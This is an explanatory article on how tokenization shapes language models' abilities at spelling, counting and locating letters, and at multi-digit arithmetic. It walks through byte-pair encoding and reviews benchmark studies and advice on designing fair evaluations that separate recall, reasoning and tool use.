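# Tokenization and capability gaps in language models: how to measure them when models use tools

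## How text is split into tokens

Tokenization turns text into numbers before a language model reads it. A fixed program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into chunks called tokens, often several characters long, and replaces each chunk with its number in a list. The model works on those numbers and never receives the letters. The standard example of the trouble this can cause is counting the r's in "strawberry". There are three, but even the largest models used to answer two, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). Many newer models get it right. Evaluators should still care how a model reached the answer, because one that spells the word out first or runs a line of code can be right without being any better at letters than its predecessor, and it may fail without that extra step.

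Failures like this one, where a model does badly on a task but well on tasks that people find harder, are called capability gaps. The claim that tokenization causes this gap is less settled than the popular account suggests. Uzan and Pinter (2026), whose *CharBench* is a large set of test questions about letters in words, point out that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions.

### Byte-pair encoding on four words

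Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant method and lists GPT, Llama and Mistral among the model families that use it. BPE builds a vocabulary (the list of allowed tokens) from a sample of text, starting with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen.

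Take a tiny sample in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The first four merges go like this:

| Merge | Count | Where the pair occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| e + s | 9 | newest (6), widest (3) | es |
| es + t | 9 | newest (6), widest (3) | est |
| l + o | 7 | low (5), lower (2) | lo |
| lo + w | 7 | low (5), lower (2) | low |

Two of these steps involve a tie. At the start, e + s and s + t both occur 9 times, and later l + o and o + w both occur 7 times. In each case the procedure takes the pair it met first. This choice affects later counts. The pair w + e starts with a count of 8, from "lower" and "newest", but the first merge makes the second e of "newest" part of "es". That leaves w + e with only the 2 occurrences in "lower", too few to be merged next.

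The sample contains ten different letters, so after four merges the vocabulary has fourteen entries. Numbered in order of appearance, the letters are 0 to 9, "es" is 10, "est" is 11, "lo" is 12 and "low" is 13. To encode "lowest", a word that is not in the sample, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the four merges in order. This produces "low" and "est", so the model receives 13 and 11.

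Neither number contains any letters. A w on its own would be encoded as 2, but no one could tell from the number 13 that its token contains a w. *How many letters R are there in the word STRAWBERRY?*, a post on the machine-learning blog FastML, compares this to asking how many letters E are in 77. The question makes sense only after someone writes the number out as "seventy seven", which has four.

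Six more merges on the same sample would turn "newest" and "widest" into single tokens, while the rarer "lower" would stay in three pieces. Real vocabularies work the same way on a larger scale. Common words tend to become single tokens and rare words split into several, so the letters of the most common words are often the hardest for a model to access.

### Where BPE came from, and why developers put up with it

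BPE began as a way to shrink files. In February 1994, Philip Gage's *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* described a program that finds the most common pair of adjacent bytes in a file and replaces it everywhere with a byte the file does not use. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage, roughly one letter of English text. In Gage's example, the string is ABABCABCD. Replacing AB with X gives XXCXCD, and replacing XC with Y gives XYYD, which is four characters plus a small table for undoing the substitutions. *Between words and characters*, a 2021 history of tokenization, traces equivalent algorithms to earlier work on language in 1975 and on genetic sequences in 1984.

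Gage's merging method entered language processing through machine translation. Translation networks of the mid-2010s used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no good way to handle other words, a serious handicap in languages like German that form new compounds freely. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, applied the method to the characters within words. Their paper includes a short program that runs on the same four-word sample as above, with an end-of-word marker added to each word. Their scheme keeps frequent words whole and can represent any unfamiliar word as a string of smaller pieces.

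A tokenizer that merged characters would still need over 130,000 symbols before its first merge to cover all of Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's written characters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) went back to merging bytes, of which there are only 256. Plain byte merging wasted vocabulary on near-duplicates such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different categories of character, with an exception for spaces. The resulting vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

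Two other methods are common. WordPiece, which Google's BERT model uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging pieces, but it picks the pair that most improves a simple statistical model's fit to the text, and it splits a new word by taking the longest matching piece first (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, 2020). The Unigram method, from *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), instead starts with far too many pieces and repeatedly discards the least useful ones. It splits a string in whichever way is most probable given the pieces that remain.

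Developers split text into tokens rather than letters mainly to reduce computation. A model does work for every position in its input, and "newest" takes up six positions as letters but only one as a token. *Between words and characters* describes the slower training and running caused by long sequences as a major obstacle to character-level models. Sennrich and colleagues add that longer sequences force a network to carry information over greater distances. Byte-level models exist and are useful for checking whether tokenization causes a given failure, but most developers have chosen to save computation and accepted that the model doesn't receive individual letters.

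### One word, many segmentations

A segmentation is the way a particular string is split into tokens. BPE always splits the same string the same way, but the same word, as a person sees it, is often a different string. In GPT-style tokenizers, the space before a word is usually part of the word's token. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "dictionary", which is a single token with a space in front but splits into d + ictionary without one. The plural with a space in front splits into diction + aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" splits into d + icion + ary.

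Capitals and punctuation have similar effects. Rabe and colleagues ran sixteen variants of "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer and got 22 distinct tokens. The bare lower-case word splits into str + aw + berry, while the capitalized version gives different pieces, such as RAW and ERRY. An apostrophe in front splits off the s, giving 's + tr + aw + berry. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't merge across character categories, so a digit written directly after a word always starts a new token. Long numbers also break into groups in ways that affect arithmetic.

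Tokenization complicates writing test questions because putting a word in quotation marks, starting a line with it or capitalizing it can change the model's input more than the change on the page suggests.

### How a model can learn spelling anyway

The same inconsistency can help a model learn which letters its tokens stand for. Training text contains "dictionary" with and without its space, in the plural, in capitals and with typos, and predicting text well requires treating all those token sequences as forms of one word. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this should appear in more than 200 different segmentations in a large text collection, many of which share no tokens. A model could memorize each equivalence separately, but learning the letters in each token would cover them all, including segmentations that were not in its training text.

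They tested the idea on a small scale, with simple word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) instead of a full language model. They randomly re-split some of the words in the training text, trained the vectors on it, and then checked how well a small classifier could tell from a token's vector whether the token contained a given letter. Re-splitting 5% of words raised the classifier's score from 63.2 to 66.0, where chance is about 50. Re-splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in a small training set. The effect is modest, so variety in segmentation can't be the whole explanation.

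Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, investigated where the rest of this character-level information comes from by training small language models from scratch on altered text and applying a similar classifier. On ordinary web text, the classifier was right 66.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they replaced the letters at random, so that no real words were left, its accuracy was still 58.2%. The only remaining regularity came from the tokenizer. Which letters BPE joins and which it leaves at a boundary depends on the merge order, and this creates statistical patterns in which tokens follow one another.

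English spelling is another clue to the letters in a token. A further experiment split every word into three-letter chunks instead of using BPE. The classifier did no better than guessing (50.1%) for chunks at the start of a word, but reached 80.3% for later chunks. Only certain letters can plausibly follow the ones before, as with "tch" after a short vowel, so a chunk's neighbours help predict its letters. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how much the same clues matter in large ones.

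Models may also learn which letters a token contains from text that spells words out, such as word lists, spelling lessons, or someone typing "t h e". This probably plays some part, and Sato and Sasano concede that they could not rule it out, but the evidence that it is the main source is weak. Very common words should benefit most because they have the most chances to appear spelled out, yet Kaushal and Mahowald found that letters were if anything slightly harder to recover from common tokens than from rare ones.

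Models learn a lot of spelling, which Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) called the "spelling miracle" in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM spelled over 99% of English test words correctly after seeing 20 examples. The 11-billion-parameter T5, even with extra training on the task, correctly spelled 68% of the most common words, most of which were single tokens for it, and 90% of the rarest. Later models can spell well at smaller sizes. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 could spell out 94.4% of a large set of single tokens. They also found that a token's input vector encodes its first letter fairly reliably and the later ones much less so. The network reconstructs those later letters in its later layers as it writes the spelling.

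This makes FastML's analogy a little too strong. Language models evidently can often expand the token by writing out its letters one at a time, although the blog says they cannot expand it the way a person expands 77. It is a separate question whether a model can use the letters without first writing them down.

### Model, scaffold, system and route

The model is the trained network alone, which takes in and produces tokens. The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is everything around the model that shapes its work: the prompts, the tools, the control loop that feeds results back in, the memory and any checks on the output. The system is the model together with its scaffold and any other models it can call. Someone who types a question into a commercial chatbot is using a system, and may be unable to tell which part of it produced the answer.

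The route is the way the system arrived at an answer. For the r's in "strawberry" there are five:

- Recall: the training text contained the answer, perhaps because so many people have written about this very question, and the model repeats it.
- Direct computation: the model works out the count inside the network, from what it has learned about the letters in its tokens, and writes only the result.
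- Written reasoning: the model spells the word out in text first, so that each letter gets a token of its own, and counts from that.
- Tool call: the model writes a request to an outside program, for instance a line of Python that counts letters, and reads the result.
- Delegation: the model hands the question to another model and passes on the reply.

Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes for itself before answering. A direct answer involves no written reasoning or tools, so it can come only from recall or direct computation. The scaffold strongly affects which routes to an answer are available, and sometimes which one a model takes by default. FastML reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working inside the code editor Cursor, responded to a question about the a's in "abracadabra" with an unrequested Python script. A model can also combine routes, for example by spelling a word out, counting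 the letters and then running code to check.

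## Testing spelling, letter counting and letter position

A model may miscount the n's in "cinnamon" because it can't spell the word, or it may be able to spell the word and still miscount. An evaluator can't distinguish these failures with a single question. A useful test has separate questions on spelling, counting and position, and uses the same words in each so that the evaluator can compare the answers word by word.

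| Ability | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Write the letters of "cinnamon" in order, with spaces between them. | c i n n a m o n |
| Counting | How many times does n occur in "cinnamon"? | 3 |
| Locating (letter to position) | At which position is the last n, counting from 1? | 8 |
| Locating (position to letter) | Which letter is fifth? | a |

When a model spells a word, it can read back each letter before writing the next, but when it directly answers a question about a count or a position, it has no written letters to work from. Suppose a model spells "cinnamon" correctly but says it has two n's instead of three. It can evidently recover the letters but has trouble using them without writing them down. If it also misspells the word, the misspelling is enough to explain the wrong count.

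A useful control is to write the word as a list, "c, i, n, n, a, m, o, n", so that each letter has its own token. If a model still fails, the way tokenization hides letters can't be the whole problem. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such lists with reasoning switched off. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model, counted the items with 100% accuracy. When locating items in lists of 20 letters, it was right 83.9% of the time counting from the start, but only 16.1% when it had to name the letter at a given position from the end. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, got the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list wrong 27% of the time. Counting backwards is evidently hard in its own right, so a test of letter knowledge should count positions from the start.

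The evaluator also has to make sure that the answers are direct. Uzan and Pinter told their models to reply with only the final number, which was enough for the models they used. If a model reasons before it replies, that instruction may shorten only the visible part. The evaluator then needs to switch reasoning off in the settings, withhold all tools, and check that the model produced no reasoning tokens. The name of a configuration can be misleading. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a "non-thinking" configuration of DeepSeek-R1-32B, but explains that the model still reasons and that the configuration turns off only the accounting of that reasoning.

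Answers to position questions also depend on whether counting starts at 0 or 1. Uzan and Pinter count from 0, as programmers do, which puts the last n of "cinnamon" at 7. A model that counts from 1 instead will be wrong every time, even if it locates the letter correctly. Zhang and colleagues put three worked examples before each question to establish the convention. Recording off-by-one answers separately also helps.

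### What to vary

The true count needs the most careful balancing, because most letters in a word occur only once. A model that always answered 1 would be right for five of the six different letters in "cinnamon". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models behave much like this, giving the same count, typically 1, to nearly every question. A fair test has about as many questions with the answers 0, 2 and 3 as with the answer 1. Positions need similar balancing, or a model can score well by guessing that a last occurrence is near the end of the word.

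Word length, number of tokens and the length of the token containing the letter are harder to vary independently. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, give the example of "unbelievable", which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into un + bel + ievable. The n is in a two-letter token and the v in a seven-letter one. If a model can locate the n but not the v, the cause may be the longer token or the letter's later position, since the n is the second letter and the v the eighth. To separate these explanations, an evaluator needs pairs of words of the same length, with the letter at the same position, that the tokenizer splits differently. Finding such pairs requires access to the tokenizer, which some developers don't provide. The evaluator also needs to tokenize the whole prompt, because a quotation mark or a missing space can change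 how the word is split.

Famous words make poor test items because a model may recall the answer. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that it could at last count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that users were still getting wrong answers with "cranberry". Rare words reduce the risk of recall, and newly invented words nearly remove it.

Inventing words from random letters is simple, but it makes the test too easy. Few long tokens match a random string, so the tokenizer splits it into short tokens that each hide fewer letters from the model. Larni and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 characters per token for English words and 1.9 for random strings of the same lengths. Across models, tasks and prompts, they made 197 comparisons of scores on the two kinds of input. Only 25 of the differences were statistically significant, but random strings were easier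 in 23 of those. The effect was much larger in *Byte Language Models* (2026), where token-based models spelled at least 99% of random strings correctly but only 52 to 82% of ordinary words. It is better to invent words that look like English and check that the tokenizer splits them into tokens about as long as those of real words.

Each kind of question also needs enough items. The spelling benchmark of Rabe and colleagues has 2,450 questions on counting, 2,450 on the letter at a given position and only 100 on spelling words backwards. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the margin of error is roughly 2 with 2,450 questions and 10 percentage points with 100.

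### CharBench

An earlier benchmark, CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), covers spelling, rebuilding a word from its spelled-out letters, checking whether a word contains a letter, and several kinds of letter editing. Uzan and Pinter point out that most of its words are common and form a single token. This makes it poorly suited to studying how splitting a word into tokens affects the answer.

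CharBench uses 175,000 strings sampled from MiniPile, a text collection, and balanced across lengths from 4 to 10 characters. Templates turn each string into questions that a one-line Python function can answer, so there is no doubt about the correct result. The four tasks are to count how often a letter occurs, count how many different letters a word has, find the position of a letter's first occurrence, and find the position of its last.

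They put these questions to seven models, all without tools. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first | Find last | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
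| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 | 34.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 | 50.3 |

Counting a letter was by far the easiest task, and finding a letter's last occurrence was the hardest. Guessing probably explains part of that gap, because a count is much easier to guess than a position in a ten-letter word. Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size, at counting letters but scored lower on everything else. Mistral-7B's accuracy also fell steeply as the true count rose, as you would expect if it mostly answered 1.

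The models tended to give counts that were too low and, for last occurrences, positions that were too high, though their mistakes varied a lot. Different models mostly failed on different counting questions, so an evaluator may learn little about one model from a list of words that another fails on. Failures on last occurrences overlapped much more, except for GPT-4o's.

### Which properties go with wrong answers

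Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlate with various properties of the word. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means that accuracy falls as the property increases. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Word length | True answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | – |
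| Count different letters | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | – |
| Find first | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find last | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens in a word hardly affects how accurately models count a letter in it. Accuracy falls when the letter occurs more often and, to a lesser degree, when the word is longer. The pattern is even clearer for GPT-4o, whose accuracy has a correlation of 0.01 with the number of tokens and −0.34 with the true count.

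Models seem to be worse at locating a letter when the token holding it is long. Accuracy correlates negatively with that token's length for every model on both tasks, though for a few the correlation is close to zero. Uzan and Pinter emphasize that this is the strongest correlation of all for GPT-4o (−0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones). But on average across the models, how far into the word the letter comes matters more than token length for first occurrences, and word length matters slightly more for last ones.

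Guessing makes the results for last occurrences harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were much more likely to be right when the letter was near the end of the word, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.47. A model that doesn't know the position and guesses one near the end would produce this pattern. GPT-4o doesn't show this pattern, which is a reason to give its results more weight.

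All these correlations are modest. Even at −0.31, a straight-line relationship accounts for less than 10% of the variation, a share found by squaring the correlation.

### Spelling single tokens and counting repeated letters

Hiraoka and Inui tested spelling on its own. From the vocabularies of four models, they took every token that starts a word and consists of at least five lower-case letters. This gave 19,724 tokens for LLaMA3-8B. They excluded words made of several tokens because the split can reveal letters. For example, if "tokens" is split into "token" and "s", the final s is a token by itself. Each prompt showed three spelled-out words ("hello", "world" and "orange") followed by the token to spell, and only a perfect spelling counted as correct.

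Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.9% of its tokens correctly, compared with 94.4% for LLaMA3-8B, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy dropped with each later letter but was still above 70% at the fifth. Longer tokens were hardly more likely to contain a mistake than shorter ones. Together with the CharBench results, this hints that a long token makes it harder for a model to pick out one letter directly but doesn't make the spelling unavailable, though the two studies used different models.

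Fu and colleagues tested counting in much more detail than CharBench does. They picked 10,000 words at random from a list of about a third of a million and had eight models count every letter in each word. They marked a word wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17% of words, while four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63 to 74%. The test also partly measures spelling, since the model writes each letter next to its count. The prompt isn't ideal either, because the answer to its worked example, "strawberry", leaves out the t as printed in the paper.

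Word frequency had almost no correlation with errors (−0.05 to 0.02 for every model), which suggests that models weren't simply remembering answers for familiar words. Errors increased most strongly with the number of letter repeats in a word (a correlation of 0.45 to 0.72), followed by the number of letters (0.40 to 0.59) and the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Models rarely reported letters that weren't in the word. When a letter occurred two or three times, they usually undercounted it.

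Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting, not tokenization. Their best evidence is that when a letter occurred exactly twice, models made about as many errors whether both copies were in the same token or in different tokens.

Later work makes it unlikely that counting itself is the obstacle, at least for newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that all but the smallest models could count lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, had models count long rows of one repeated symbol, such as "a, a, a". Every model eventually failed, often by giving a round number, and extra reasoning did little to delay the failure. But Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, made its first mistake at 27 items, far more than the number of letters in an ordinary word. These results don't refute Fu and colleagues, because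 counting every item in a list is easier than picking out the r's among other letters. They do suggest that something about letters inside words adds to the difficulty.

### What correlations can show about the cause

Correlations help evaluators find where a model fails. If accuracy is lower on words with two r's than on words with one, an evaluator knows which items to include and which explanations to test next. Correlations are much weaker evidence of why the model fails, and CharBench's near-zero correlation between token count and accuracy is easy to misread.

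One problem is that the number of tokens in a word equals its length divided by the average number of characters per token. In CharBench, accuracy at counting a letter correlates negatively with both word length (−0.21) and characters per token (−0.14). A word with more tokens tends to be longer, which goes with lower accuracy, but for a given length its tokens are shorter, which goes with higher accuracy. These tendencies can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between token count and accuracy even if the way a word is split matters.

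The number of tokens in a word also doesn't measure how much tokenization hides its letters. A model doesn't receive the letters of "strawberry" whether the word arrives as one token or three. If hiding the letters hurts performance, it does so for almost every word in the test, so the effect can't show up as a difference between words. The same problem applies to the comparison of double letters by Fu and colleagues, since the letters were inside tokens in both cases. Their result is evidence against the idea that models have particular trouble adding up letters across tokens, but it doesn't show that models would do just as badly if they received the letters.

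It is also easy to blame tokenization for errors that word length could explain. Larni and colleagues asked models for the number of characters in a word and found that accuracy without reasoning or worked examples fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They attribute errors like these to tokenization, but words of six tokens are also much longer, and longer words are harder to count anyway. Length also confounds their finding that models did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, because random strings with that many tokens are shorter on average. Their comparison between strings of equal length is fairer and favours their explanation, although only a minority of the differences were significant.

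Settling the matter takes an experiment that changes the split and leaves the word alone.

### Scores for models of 2026

GPT-4o and the other models in these studies are now old. The most useful recent scores come from Larni and colleagues, who published results in October 2026 for eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the models themselves, and the set-up they describe includes no tools. Two of their tasks, counting the characters in a string and saying whether it contains a certain letter, are close to the abilities discussed here. Neither task asks how many times a letter appears, as the "strawberry" question does. The scores below are percentages correct after four worked examples. Half of the letter questions have the answer yes, so guessing would give 50% on those.

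| Model | Reasoning | Length of English words | Length of random strings | Letter in English words | Letter in random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | off | 75.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 79.0 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 91.5 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 96.5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | on | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Gemma4-31B | off | 94.5 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
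| Gemma4-31B | on | 94.5 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | on | 94.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |

Models of around 30 billion parameters now do both tasks nearly perfectly, even when they answer directly. Size makes a big difference within the Qwen3.5 family, especially on English words. Gemma4-31B scores the same with reasoning on and off. Larni and colleagues take this to mean that its reasoning adds nothing on such tasks. But the model might have hardly reasoned, so evaluators should check the number of reasoning tokens as well as the setting.

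Reasoning can lower accuracy, depending on the prompt. Recognizing palindromes requires knowing the order of the letters, not just which ones are present. Without worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.5% on this task with reasoning and 91.9% without it. With four examples, it scored 88.6% with reasoning and 95.2% without it. Almost all the extra errors were true palindromes that the model rejected.

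These models are still very poor at finding characters by position in a long text. Larni and colleagues also gave them documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the characters between two numbered positions. With four worked examples, the best score was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on.

No scores appear to have been published for the strongest closed models of 2026 on counting or locating letters inside words. The closest substitute, *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers models from 2025. It tested more than 20 models in English, Chinese and Korean, and allowed long outputs, so reasoning models could spell things out before answering. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 65.6% over ten tasks, against 89.2% for people. It came close to human accuracy at counting how often an item occurs in a text, but did poorly at counting the parts inside a word or character. Those parts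 are letters in English but components of characters in Chinese, so the result is weak evidence about English spelling in particular.

Zhang and colleagues tested closed models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but on lists of separate letters and words. They compared performance with and without reasoning only for open models. When they let Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write up to 256 reasoning tokens, its accuracy at locating letters in a list rose from 63% to 94%. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models gained nothing from reasoning and sometimes did slightly worse.

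## Testing arithmetic

Adding a comma to a number changes how a tokenizer splits it but not its value. Changing how a tokenizer splits a word without changing anything else is harder, so arithmetic has produced some of the clearest evidence that the split itself affects accuracy.

### Three ways to split a number

GPT-3's tokenizer treated digits like any other text, so a number got its own token only if BPE happened to create one. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) give the example that 710 might be a single token while 711 was not. Many developers have since adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers. PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).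 The second approach splits a long number into groups of up to three digits, starting from either end. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 start from the left, whereas people start from the right when they write commas.

Take 1234567 + 8901 = 1243468, with spaces marking the boundaries between tokens:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 8 9 0 1 | 1 2 4 3 4 6 8 |
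| Threes from the right | 1 234 567 | 8 901 | 1 243 468 |
| Threes from the left | 123 456 7 | 890 1 | 124 346 8 |

Grouping digits from the right lets a model add group by group. To add 1,234,567 and 8,901, it can add the last groups, 567 + 901 = 1468, then write 468 and carry 1. The next groups and the carry make 234 + 8 + 1 = 243, and the leading 1 stays as it is.

When digits are grouped from the left, the first token of one number, 123, counts ten-thousands, while the first token of the other, 890, counts tens, so the model has to match 890 with 456, which also counts tens. This works only because the numbers happen to differ in length by exactly three digits. If the second number were 89012, its tokens would be 890 and 12, with 890 counting hundreds. No token in 1234567 counts hundreds, so the model would have to split tokens before adding them.

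If the answer has one digit more than the longer of the two numbers, grouping digits from the left also shifts every token boundary in the answer by one place relative to that number.

### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction in which the tokenizer groups digits affects accuracy. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, and put eight solved examples before each problem. In one condition the numbers had no commas, so the tokenizer grouped digits from the left. In the other, commas in the usual places made it group them from the right. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the problems without commas and 97.8% of those with commas. GPT-4 solved 84.4% and 98.9%.

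Commas don't seem to help just because they are familiar in long numbers, since spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the model a little more computation before it answers. To check whether this explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse put separators after every third digit from the left, which adds the same number of tokens but keeps the poor grouping, and accuracy did not recover. That format is odd enough to cause errors itself, and the model sometimes "corrected" the numbers by adding zeros. However, extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which also add tokens, didn't help either.

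In Singh and Strouse's larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 with plain numbers got only 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the numbers split into 830 208 0 and 352 945 6, and the answer into 118 315 36. Adding the first groups, with the carry from the next, gives 1183, so the model has to write 118 as one token and begin the next with the leftover 3. Singh and Strouse don't claim to know the mechanism, but the errors occur exactly where the grouping breaks up a partial sum.

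Misaligned inputs seem to have caused far fewer errors. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 plain problems where the answer was as long as one of the numbers, although two-thirds of those problems added numbers of different lengths. The sum 1234567 + 8901 therefore illustrates grouping well but is a poor test for this failure. Sums whose answer has more digits than either number are a better test.

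This is stronger causal evidence than CharBench's correlations across different words, because the model, the sums and the correct answers stay the same while the grouping changes. The controls account for the most obvious side effects of adding commas. The experiment shows that one grouping was worse than another for these models, but not how they would have done with a token for each digit.

The gap was smaller in GPT-4's June 2023 version, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models can better override the effect of grouping and that Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI had not published the sizes. They also improved accuracy without changing the question. When the examples in the prompt led GPT-3.5 to rewrite the problem with commas before solving it, accuracy rose nearly to the level for problems already written with commas. Answering with commas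 without first rewriting the problem helped much less. A model that reasons in writing can therefore regroup digits itself, much as it can spell out a word.

### Arithmetic in base 1000

Grouping digits also changes what a model has to learn. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, show that a tokenizer which puts c digits in each token, counting from the right, turns base-10 arithmetic into arithmetic in base 10^c. With three digits per token, each token is a single "digit" from 0 to 999. For example, 44505 + 9416 = 53921 becomes 44 505 + 9 416 = 53 921, a sum of two-digit numbers in base 1000. The equivalence requires grouping from the right, because under left grouping a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it and may not be a power of 1000.

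Putting more digits in each token means fewer steps and fewer carries between tokens, but many more sums to know. Adding in base 10 requires the sums of 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of digits. Three-digit tokens work like base 1000, which has 1000 × 1000, or a million, pairs. In general, c digits per token require 10^(2c) sums, and an incoming carry doubles the number of cases.

A model can avoid memorizing a million sums if it learns which digits its tokens contain. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides evidence that models learn this. A simple classifier could read the last digit almost perfectly from GPT-2's vectors for single-token numbers, although it could not tell whether a number was divisible by 3. In a further experiment on six-digit addition, the model learned vectors that encoded the last digit when its tokenizer used three-digit tokens, but learned no such structure with six-digit tokens,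 which made most numbers a single token. There would be a million six-digit tokens, so each would appear rarely in training.

Large models with three-digit tokens also seem to work on the digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found distinct pathways for hundreds, tens and units in such models. So although the tokens encode numbers in base 1000, a model may still do the arithmetic in base 10.

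The size of the tokens a model writes may matter more than the size of those it reads. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models on three-digit addition and varied the two sizes independently. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits at once, and an error in training doesn't show which digit was wrong. If it writes one digit at a time, it gets a separate correction for each. The models wrote digits in reverse order, units first, to keep carries simple.

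These are the average accuracies of the five best saved versions in each condition:

| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Exactly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0 |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9 |
| One token | Single digits | 98.6 |
| One token | One token | 85.3 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how the output is tokenized. These scores alone don't show that, since the two mixed conditions score almost the same and only the model with whole-number tokens on both sides does badly. The researchers rely more on two other findings: models that wrote their answers the same way progressed similarly during training, and the models' internal computations differed by output format. Just before the answer, models that wrote single digits had computed little beyond the first digit, while models that wrote whole numbers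 had computed all three.

When two models split numbers into different tokens, comparing their arithmetic can mean comparing two different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 reported how the models' tokenizers split numbers. Another 83 compared models with different number tokens without mentioning the difference.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

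In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add two-digit numbers. Features are patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable property of the text. The researchers found two calculations running in parallel. For 36 + 59, one added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated an answer near 92. The other used the final 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ended in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

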